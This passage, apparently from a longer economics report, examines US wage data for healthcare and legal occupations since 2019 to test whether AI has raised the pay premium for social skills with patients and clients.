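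Patient contact doesn't explain this ranking. Aides and doctors gained relative to other workers, but therapists, who spend much of the day with patients, lost slightly more ground than laboratory staff, who seldom meet them. Nurses' pay grew at almost exactly the average rate. Pay growth also varied widely among therapists. It was 16.8 percent for physical therapists and 17.5 percent for occupational therapists, but 36.5 percent for respiratory therapists, who treat people with breathing problems. That larger increase is more likely due to demand for respiratory care during the pandemic than to a sudden rise in the value of their social skills.

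Medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' dictation, did worst, and their number fell by 26 percent. This is consistent with software having taken over their work. It shows that a healthcare job can suffer when technology does its main task, but it doesn't show that social skills protect other healthcare jobs.

Comparing jobs with broadly similar training removes some of the differences between these occupations. The four pairs below use the same wage data.

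| More patient contact | Pay growth (percent) | Less patient contact | Pay growth (percent) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse practitioners | 22.8 | Nurse anesthetists | 37.2 | −14.4 |
| Respiratory therapists | 36.5 | Clinical laboratory staff | 22.9 | +13.6 |
| Licensed practical nurses | 38.2 | Surgical technologists | 37.1 | +1.1 |
| Medical assistants | 29.1 | Medical equipment preparers | 27.8 | +1.3 |

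Two of the pairs show almost no difference, and the other two show large differences in opposite directions. Nurse practitioners and nurse anesthetists are both registered nurses with graduate training. Anesthetists' pay grew much faster, even though their patients are often unconscious and practitioners spend much of their time examining and advising patients. Supply may explain this, since the number of nurse practitioners rose by 61 percent and nurse anesthetists by only 19 percent. Other pairs would give different results, but a strong general premium for patient contact should have appeared more consistently.

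Low-wage workers in general made pay gains after the pandemic, and that is enough to explain the rapid pay growth of home health aides, who look like the best case for a rising premium for social skills. The pay of dishwashers, who need little social skill, rose by 41 percent, even more than that of aides. The number of aides also grew quickly, by 36 percent from 2019 to 2025. This suggests rising demand for care, but not necessarily a higher reward for social skill.

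All these comparisons are rough, so differences of one or two points in the tables mean little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics combines three years of surveys to produce each year's figures, which makes them less useful for measuring change, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. *OEWS Wages*, from California's employment department (EDD), discourages comparisons between periods. The bureau also changed its occupation codes between 2019 and 2021, adopted a new estimation method in 2021 and revised its wage calculations in 2022.

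The wage figures also exclude overtime and extra pay for night shifts, which matter to nurses. They don't cover self-employed people or partners in unincorporated practices, including many doctors. About half of the six years came before ChatGPT's release, so even an accurate growth figure would mix the pandemic years with the years of generative AI.

### Pay by medical specialty

Doctors offer a closer comparison because they all have a medical degree and a license. Family doctors, psychiatrists and pediatricians depend heavily on conversation with patients or their parents. Radiologists mainly interpret scans and pathologists mainly examine tissue. AI is relatively good at this kind of image analysis. If patient contact had become more valuable relative to image analysis, pay should have risen faster for family doctors, psychiatrists and pediatricians than for radiologists and pathologists.

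| Specialty | May 2019 | May 2025 | Growth (percent) | Relative wage growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family medicine | $213,270 | $255,820 | 20.0 | −10.5 |
| Psychiatry | $220,430 | $269,940 | 22.5 | −8.0 |
| General pediatrics | $184,410 | $212,110 | 15.0 | −15.4 |
| General internal medicine | $201,440 | $267,200 | 32.6 | +2.2 |
| Anesthesiology | $261,730 | $360,570 | 37.8 | +7.3 |
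| Surgery, except eye surgery\* | $252,040 | $377,580 | 49.8 | +19.4 |
| Radiology | no separate figure | $381,530 | – | – |
| Pathology | no separate figure | $285,420 | – | – |

The table doesn't allow a reliable comparison with radiology and pathology, because the 2019 figures include both in a large group with other specialties such as cardiology and emergency medicine. The group's average pay rose by 39 percent, but radiologists and pathologists made up only 8 percent of it in 2025, so their pay could have grown much faster or much more slowly.

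Pay in the three high-contact specialties fell behind pay for workers in general, and even further behind pay for surgeons and anesthesiologists. On its face, this is evidence against a rising premium for patient contact. General internal medicine is an exception, though internists also rely on long conversations with patients and do much of the same work as family doctors. A gap of almost 13 points between two such similar specialties suggests that something other than social skill drives these figures.

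Part of the difference may come from how the bureau measured high pay. In 2019, it sorted most employers' wage data into 12 intervals, but by 2025 it had exact wage rates for most employers. An average based on intervals is least reliable for the highest earners, because the top interval has no upper limit. If the old method understated surgeons' pay, the switch would exaggerate their raise. An actual increase of 50 percent in six years would be remarkable when average pay rose by 30 percent. The figures for family doctors and pediatricians, who earn less, are probably more reliable, but that doesn't make comparisons with surgeons more reliable.

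Radiologists currently earn 49 percent more than family doctors and 80 percent more than pediatricians, but some of the gap reflects their longer training. Psychiatry and pathology are a closer comparison because each typically requires four years of training after medical school. Pathologists earn about 6 percent more than psychiatrists, even though psychiatrists' work depends far more on talking to patients. A large premium for patient contact therefore seems unlikely, though other differences between the two specialties could be offsetting one.

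But doctors also use social skills outside patient contact. Radiologists and pathologists explain findings to colleagues, and surgeons coordinate teams in the operating room. High salaries in surgery could therefore include a return to leading a team well, which the wage tables can't separate from the return to surgical skill.

### Fees, licenses and an aging population

Doctors' pay depends heavily on what insurers pay for each service. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, uses a fee schedule that prices each service based mainly on the work and costs involved. Private insurers negotiate their own prices, often using Medicare's as a reference point. These prices don't normally depend on a doctor's manner with patients.

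An example with invented numbers shows how such fees could affect the gains from AI. A radiologist gets $40 per scan and reads 10 an hour, while a family doctor gets $100 per visit and sees 4 patients an hour, so each brings in $400 an hour. AI then cuts the time per scan from 6 minutes to 5, and note-writing software cuts the family doctor's time per visit from 15 minutes to 12.

| Use of the time saved | Services per hour | Revenue per hour |
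|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reads more scans | 12 | $480 |
| Family doctor sees more patients | 5 | $500 |
| Family doctor spends longer listening | 4 | $400 |

The doctor who spends the extra time with patients brings in $100 an hour less than the one who uses it to see more of them. In Freund and Mann's model, automating paperwork raises the return to the social part of a job. Here, automation frees time for that part, but doctors bring in more fees by using the time to see additional patients. The result would be different if satisfied patients brought in enough new ones to fill an otherwise empty schedule, or if an insurer paid bonuses for good communication.

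The radiologist's gain may not last either. If insurers notice that scans take less time and cut the fee from $40 to $33.33, revenue returns to $400 an hour. Radiologists' pay would then rise and fall because of AI without any change in the value of their skills. Wages can also affect fees. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, uses these wage data in research on improving how Medicare calculates payments.

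Licenses protect pay by limiting who may do the work, but they protect some doctors more than others. The rapid growth in the number of nurse practitioners probably creates more competition for family doctors and pediatricians than for surgeons, because nurse practitioners can provide much of the same routine care. That could explain some of the weak pay growth in family medicine and pediatrics, even if patients valued a good conversation with their doctor as much as ever.

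Demand for care from an aging population, by contrast, raises pay, though not for everyone. Older people need more home care, heart treatment and joint replacements, while fewer births mean fewer patients for pediatricians. Demand therefore differs across the three high-contact specialties, and comparing pediatricians' pay with surgeons' would confuse the effect of patients' changing ages with a change in the value of social skill.

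Strong demand also doesn't raise pay if enough new workers arrive. *NP, PA and RN compensation in 2025*, from Becker's Hospital Review, cites government projections that jobs will grow from 2024 to 2034 by 40 percent for nurse practitioners, 20 percent for physician assistants and 5 percent for registered nurses. Pay growth since 2019 is in the opposite order, at 22.8 percent for nurse practitioners, 25.7 percent for physician assistants and 30.9 percent for registered nurses. The two periods barely overlap, so these figures don't show that job growth holds pay down, but they are a reason not to treat growth in a care occupation as evidence of a rising premium. Nurses' pay may have grown faster because hospitals struggled to fill existing jobs, which can happen without job growth.

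### Separating social skill from AI

A convincing test would compare people who have the same specialty, fee rules and hours but differ in how well they deal with patients. Patients' ratings of how clearly a doctor explains things would be a better measure than an O\*NET score, which is the same for every family doctor. Researchers would have to adjust the ratings for how sick the patients are, because someone in severe pain may give a good doctor a low score.

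Clinics adopt AI at different times, which could help researchers estimate its effect on pay. They could check whether the pay gap between highly rated doctors and their colleagues grew more at clinics that had introduced AI note-taking software than at clinics that had yet to do so. Both groups would need similar fee changes and staff shortages. Other differences, such as a new bonus for patient satisfaction, could also look like an effect of the software.

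Pay data alone might not show a change in how much social skills are worth to a clinic. For nurses on fixed pay scales, researchers would need to track promotions and changes of employer too. They would also need to record whether staff use the time AI saves them to be with patients or to check AI-generated records.

There is some evidence that technology can shift care work towards patients. Liepmann and Hegewisch cite a study of Japanese nursing homes by Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston, in which robots took over heavy lifting and monitoring, so staff could concentrate more on residents. Freund and Mann's model requires this change in working time. The change would raise the return to social skill only if homes could tell which staff were good with residents and had the money to pay them more.

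AI's replies to patients' written questions already cast doubt on Liepmann and Hegewisch's assumption that machines can't take over human interaction itself. If clinics let AI handle routine questions, the patients who still see a person may be the most frightened or those with the most complicated problems. Skill with these patients could become more valuable to clinics even as they employ fewer people to talk to patients. Average pay by occupation would not show that change, because it doesn't separate the clinicians who are best with these patients from their colleagues.

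## What do wages show for lawyers and other legal workers?

Since 2019, lawyers' pay has roughly kept up with pay in general, while legal secretaries' pay has fallen well behind. This fits the idea that technology is making document work cheaper, but it doesn't show whether pay has risen faster for lawyers who are good with clients than for other lawyers. Law should be a better place than healthcare to look for such a difference, because large clients negotiate fees directly with law firms and partners share the profits. A lawyer who wins and keeps clients can therefore claim a larger share of the money they bring in than a nurse or a family doctor can.

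### Who does which part of the work

Legal work combines document work, judgment and client contact. Document work means researching precedent, reviewing files and drafting. Judgment includes deciding which claims to pursue and when to settle. Client contact includes winning the client's business, finding out what happened and persuading the client to follow advice.

Paralegals and legal secretaries mostly do document work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes paralegals as helping lawyers by investigating facts, preparing documents or researching precedent. It says legal secretaries prepare papers such as summonses and motions, and may help with research. In large firms, associates, the salaried lawyers below the partners, do much of the remaining document work. Partners usually make the main judgments and look after the clients.

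Job titles are only a rough guide to client contact, because small firms divide the work less sharply. A lawyer who practices alone may do all of it, and a paralegal in an immigration practice may spend most of the day interviewing clients.

So far, AI has mainly sped up document work. HCAMag's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* cites a February 2026 survey by the legal research company LexisNexis, which found that more than half of lawyers using AI tools were already producing such work faster.

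### Pay by occupation since 2019

The 2019 figures for lawyers, law clerks and all occupations come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2019 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, and the 2025 figures come from the bureau's May 2026 release. The last two columns show relative wage growth in percentage points.

| Occupation | Median hourly pay, May 2019 | Median hourly pay, May 2025 | Growth (percent) | Relative growth, median | Relative growth, mean |
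|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | $59.11 | $76.76 | 29.9 | +1.8 | −2.5 |
| Judicial law clerks | $25.97 | $31.21 | 20.2 | −7.9 | −8.6 |
| Paralegals | $24.87 | $30.24 | 21.6 | −6.5 | −3.8 |
| Legal secretaries | $22.74 | $26.72 | 17.5 | −10.6 | −11.3 |
| All occupations | $19.14 | $24.51 | 28.1 | 0 | 0 |

Relative to all workers' pay, lawyers' pay rose slightly when measured by the median and fell slightly when measured by the mean. Both changes are too small to mean much. In 2019, the Bureau of Labor Statistics updated older survey answers using the average wage growth of a broad group of occupations, which blurs differences between similar jobs.

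Legal secretaries clearly fell behind lawyers, by 12 points on the median and 9 on the mean. Paralegals fell behind by 8 points on the median but only 1 on the mean. Wage compression after the pandemic can't explain these gaps, because it should have helped lower-paid staff catch up with lawyers.

Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by 7 percent for legal secretaries but rose by 15 percent for lawyers and 19 percent for paralegals. Paralegal jobs should have shrunk too if AI were simply replacing document workers. Firms may have moved work from secretaries and associates to paralegals. AI may also have made paralegal work easier, letting more people do it and holding down pay, as Althoff and Reichardt's model predicts for some occupations. But other changes since 2019, including some before ChatGPT's release, could have produced the same pattern.

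Judicial law clerks provide weak evidence that lawyers earn more for dealing with clients. Clerks typically have law degrees and do research and drafting for judges, but they have no clients, and their pay fell about 8 points behind pay in general. The evidence is weak because courts set clerks' pay and the occupation had only 13,290 jobs in 2025.

More importantly, these figures, like those for doctors, leave out the self-employed and many partners, who bring in many of the profession's clients. They mainly cover salaried lawyers, including associates, government lawyers and in-house lawyers.

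### Starting salaries with two peaks

New lawyers' salaries fall into two clusters. *Jobs & JDs Employment for the Class of 2025* (Gray and Taylor, 2026) analyzes 22,715 salaries collected by the National Association for Law Placement (NALP), where Gray and Taylor both work. Half were between $60,000 and $100,000, and 21.5 percent were about $225,000, the usual rate at the largest firms. The mean was $128,412, but few graduates earned close to that.

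When salaries fall into two clusters, the average can change without any employer changing what it pays. Suppose that seven of ten graduates earn $80,000 and three earn $225,000, for an average of $123,500. If one of the three takes an $80,000 job instead, the average falls 12 percent, to $109,000.

The median can mislead in the same way. Median starting pay in private practice fell by 3.1 percent for the class of 2025, to $155,000, but it was flat or rose at firms of every size except those with 101 to 250 lawyers. Gray and Taylor attribute the overall fall partly to a smaller share of graduates joining the largest firms and partly to mergers that moved firms between size categories.

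The published averages also overstate what graduates earn. Salary data are more complete for large firms, which raises the mean by an estimated 5.5 percent. The averages also leave out graduates without full-time, long-term jobs, about 10 percent of the class of 2024, according to LawHub's *Job outcomes and salaries*.

Not all large firms pay first-year associates $225,000. ABA Journal's *Think new BigLaw associates are all making $225K?* (2025) reports a median first-year salary of $215,000 at firms with more than 700 lawyers. NALP (2026) reports a median of $225,000 for graduates who joined firms with more than 500 lawyers. NALP's figure may be higher because it counts graduates, who are concentrated at the firms that hire the most and pay the best.

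None of this measures a premium for social skills. The median starting salary is $84,000 at firms with ten or fewer lawyers, where beginners usually meet clients soonest. Starting pay is highest at the largest firms, where new lawyers tend to have the least client contact. Those firms compete for graduates with top grades and can charge clients a lot for their work.

Later pay rises at large firms don't reveal much about social skill either. In June 2026, the New York firm Milbank adopted a scale from $235,000 for first-year associates to $455,000 for senior ones. Henderson (2026), in *BigLaw boosts bonuses, pay for associates creating new market rate*, reports that these salaries had become the market rate by November. Base pay on such a scale depends on seniority, so associates at the same level earn the same base salary however well they work with clients. Any reward for being good with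 clients must come through bonuses, promotion or a move to another firm.

### Partners who bring in clients

The closest measure of a client premium is the link between a partner's pay and their originations, the fees from clients that the firm credits the partner with bringing in. Major, Lindsey & Africa, a legal recruiting company, surveys partners at large US firms about both every two years. ABA Journal's *Average BigLaw partner compensation increased 26% in 2 years* reports that average pay in the 2024 survey was $1.4 million, up 26 percent from two years earlier. It attributes most of that increase to a 26 percent rise in average originations.

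That sounds like a large reward for winning clients, but the two averages could rise together even if the reward stayed the same. Suppose a firm pays partners 25 cents for each dollar of fees from their own work and 15 cents for each dollar they originate. Two partners each do $2 million of work, but one originates $6 million and the other $1 million. If the firm raises all its rates by 26 percent and keeps the same clients, their pay changes as follows:

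| | Pay before | Pay after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner with many clients | $1,400,000 | $1,764,000 | 26 percent |
| Partner with few clients | $650,000 | $819,000 | 26 percent |

Average pay and average originations both rise by 26 percent, as in the survey. The gap between the partners grows from $750,000 to $945,000, but the firm still pays 15 cents for each dollar of originations, and the percentage gap stays the same.

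Higher rates may explain the whole increase in the survey. LeanLaw's *Compensation Models for Corporate Law Firms*, a software vendor's blog post, reports the survey's finding that partners' hourly rates rose by 36 percent. If associates' rates rose as quickly, the average partner's clients bought about 7 percent less legal work.

Partner pay has since grown more slowly. Law360's *Pay Up, Hours Down For BigLaw Partners* reports an October 2026 survey in which average pay rose by 10 percent between 2023 and 2025, to just over $1.5 million, while billable hours fell by about 4 percent. Pay per billable hour therefore rose by about 15 percent. Partners may now earn more from their client relationships and less from their own hours, but higher billing rates would also raise pay per hour. The timing also shows little sign of an AI effect, since partner pay grew much faster between 2021 and 2023,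 mostly before firms had generative AI tools.

Changes in how firms divide their profits are better evidence that client relationships have become more valuable to the partners who have them. Under the traditional "lockstep" system, partners with the same seniority get the same share, however many clients they bring in. Rubino (2026), in *Biglaw's Lockstep Partner Compensation Is Dying*, attributes the system's decline to the market for partners who switch firms. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Firms Keep Spending Money to Make Money in Talent Market* also describes firms shifting from competing hard for junior lawyers to recruiting expensive partners.

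When a law firm switches from lockstep pay, which is based on seniority, to pay based on the business each partner brings in, it starts rewarding partners for having clients. Partners with clients can get this reward because, unlike the Italian restaurant managers, they have rival employers who want to hire them and can see some of the business they would bring. But the immediate cause of the change is competition between firms, which could have grown without AI.

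### What a client list measures

Originations are a poor measure of social skill because many clients come to a partner for other reasons. A partner who takes over a bank's account from a retiring colleague may get credit for millions of dollars in fees without persuading anyone to hire the firm. Other clients choose the firm for its reputation, or choose a patent lawyer because she won a similar case.

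Counting only new clients would exclude inherited accounts, but it would also miss the skill it takes to keep a difficult client for ten years, and it would favor partners in growing fields. If the firm always credits the partner who first won the client, the colleague who answers the client's calls gets no credit.

Retirements could help separate these causes. When a partner retires and the firm divides the clients among several successors, researchers could check which successors keep the clients and get more work from them, much like the comparison of grocery stores before and after a new manager arrives. The test would work best if the firm didn't give the most loyal clients to its favorite partners. When clients follow a partner to another firm, the relationship also belongs to that partner, but they may be following the partner's legal expertise.

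### Where a fee cut would fall

Large clients have begun to demand a share of what law firms save by using AI. HCAMag, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Morgan Stanley and Citigroup have told large law firms to expect new payment arrangements. Goldman Sachs has asked firms to disclose how much time AI saves them. Citigroup's head of legal, Adam Meshel, expects costs per transaction to "come down significantly" if AI has reduced the hours. Morgan Stanley plans to put most of its outside legal work up for competitive bidding by the end of 2026, using arrangements such as fixed fees.

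The banks are targeting the leverage model, in which partners profit by charging much more for associates' hours than those hours cost the firm. In an example with invented numbers, a case takes 20 partner hours at $1,500, 100 associate hours at $800 and 50 paralegal hours at $300, so the bill is $125,000. Associates cost the firm $250 an hour and paralegals $60. AI then halves the associate and paralegal hours, and the firm gives its staff other work or employs fewer of them.

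| | Client pays | Staff cost | Left for partners and overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $125,000 | $28,000 | $97,000 |
| Hourly billing, same rates | $77,500 | $14,000 | $63,500 |
| Fixed fee, unchanged | $125,000 | $14,000 | $111,000 |
| Fixed fee, cut by 30 percent | $87,500 | $14,000 | $73,500 |

Under hourly billing, the client gets the savings automatically, and partners lose about a third of what they used to earn from the case. The firm would have to raise its rates by 43 percent to make up the loss. With a fixed fee, partners keep the savings until the client negotiates a lower price. They still earn more than before as long as the fee falls by less than 11 percent.

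Partners wouldn't share a loss equally. A partner whom the bank trusts could threaten to take the bank's business to another firm, so partners without clients of their own might bear most of the loss. The client premium would then rise even though the average partner earned less.

Large firms would find it hard to cut associates' base pay because they compete on a common salary scale. Associates are more likely to see fewer jobs, smaller bonuses and slower promotion. Paralegals have no such scale, so their pay or hours could fall more directly. But fixed fees also encourage firms to give work to whoever can do it most cheaply. A paralegal who can use AI to review documents as well as an associate would save the firm $190 an hour in this example, and might be able to ask for a raise.

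Fixed fees could also increase the reward for social skill. Under hourly billing, if a partner needs one two-hour client meeting instead of three, the bill in this example falls by $6,000. With a fixed fee, the firm earns the same amount and the partner has four more hours for other work.

Law firms may be slow to move away from hourly billing. Gretta Rusanow, who advises law firms at Citi, told the *Financial Times* that she wasn't yet seeing a formal, firm-wide shift. She expects firms to charge fixed fees for routine work and bill by the hour for more complex work. Social skills such as understanding the client probably matter most in complex cases, where firms would still earn more from longer meetings.

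### Billing rates and junior hiring so far

Lower fees had not reduced law firms' overall revenue by mid-2026. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) attributes the revenue growth at large firms to higher rates and AI-related work, although clients were slower to pay. HCAMag reports that associates' average hourly rate at the largest firms reached $798 in 2026, up 33 percent since 2023, while partners' rates rose 29 percent.

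Associates' rates rose slightly faster than partners'. If AI had made document work cheap and partners' advice more valuable, partners' rates should have risen faster. One possible reason associates' rates rose more is that associates now get more done in an hour, so firms charge more per hour and bill fewer hours. Rates alone can't show whether that happened.

Associates at large firms haven't lost pay either. Chambers' *Associate salary war is back on*, based on a survey of 8,200 associates between September 2025 and January 2026, reports raises above inflation. Azar and colleagues, by contrast, found that starting pay fell in junior positions exposed to AI. The results may differ because the largest law firms pay on a shared scale and cut hiring instead of pay.

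Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 graduates from the class of 2025, 7.5 percent fewer than the year before. This was the first drop since the class of 2014. Gray, who heads NALP, writes that it could be a correction after several years of unusually heavy hiring, or a lasting change driven partly by generative AI. Private firms also cut entry-level hiring sharply in 2010, after the financial crisis, and again in 2015.

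The class of 2025 was 7 percent smaller than the previous one, so large firms hired about one in five employed graduates in both years. That makes the fall in hiring less striking, but demand may still have weakened, since these firms usually have more applicants than places. The timing is a better reason to doubt that AI was the main cause. Large firms usually choose new associates through summer programs about a year before graduation, so they made many of these decisions by mid-2024. Those programs have since shrunk further, and NALP expects another fall for the class of 2026, which will be a better test of AI's effect.

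### Do lawyers who are good with clients gain?

Freund and Mann's model predicts that when software takes over work such as a junior lawyer's document review, pay should rise for lawyers who are good with clients relative to other lawyers. Partner and associate pay gives some support for this. Average partner pay rose by 10 percent between 2023 and 2025, while the top starting salary for associates rose by only 4.4 percent, from $225,000 to $235,000, between 2024 and 2026.

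But partners earn money from associates' work as well as from their own work with clients. They keep much of the difference between what clients pay for associates' hours and what the associates cost. Associates' billing rates have risen far more than their starting salaries, so partners may have gained mainly from charging more for document work. If the banks succeed in cutting those charges, partner pay could fall even if skill with clients became more valuable.

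Evidence on pay by AI use is even less direct. HCAMag cites a 67 percent pay premium for AI skills in professional services, but that figure covers much more than law and doesn't measure skill with clients.

Deal cycles can also change lawyers' pay in ways that look like a change in the value of social skills. When mergers slow, lawyers who handle them bring in less revenue, however good they are with clients. Global Legal Post's *AmLaw 200 partner pay hits record $1.4m* reports that demand for legal services was high in 2023, particularly in litigation, despite a downturn in mergers. LawFuel's *Litigation Won The First Round Of The 2026 Pay War* (2026) reports that the first six firms to match Milbank's raise in June 2026 were all litigation firms, while firms that depend on deals held back. AI has also created legal work, for instance on data centers, which raises pay for lawyers in those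 fields regardless of their social skills.

When firms compete for lawyers, raises spread even to firms where lawyers have not become more productive. When firms bid for partners with clients, those partners keep more of the fees they bring in, so the measured client premium rises even if they are no better at winning business. The supply of beginners also changed when a federal hiring freeze in January 2025 cut the number of new graduates in federal jobs by 37 percent, leaving more of them looking for work elsewhere.

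Licensing rules mainly affect pay comparisons between lawyers and their staff. The Department of Labor lists a law degree and a state license as the usual requirements for lawyers, and the license generally requires passing a bar exam. Even if software enables a paralegal to give good legal advice, the paralegal generally can't sell it to clients without a lawyer. Lawyers' pay could therefore hold up better than paralegals' even if clients placed no extra value on a lawyer's social skills. But licensing can't explain a growing pay gap between licensed lawyers.

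The banks' new arrangements could provide a better test, because some clients will move to fixed fees before others. Researchers could compare partners in the same firm and field whose clients switched at different times, and check whether pay rose more after the switch for those with the best record of keeping clients. They would need to exclude inherited clients and control for each partner's outside offers.
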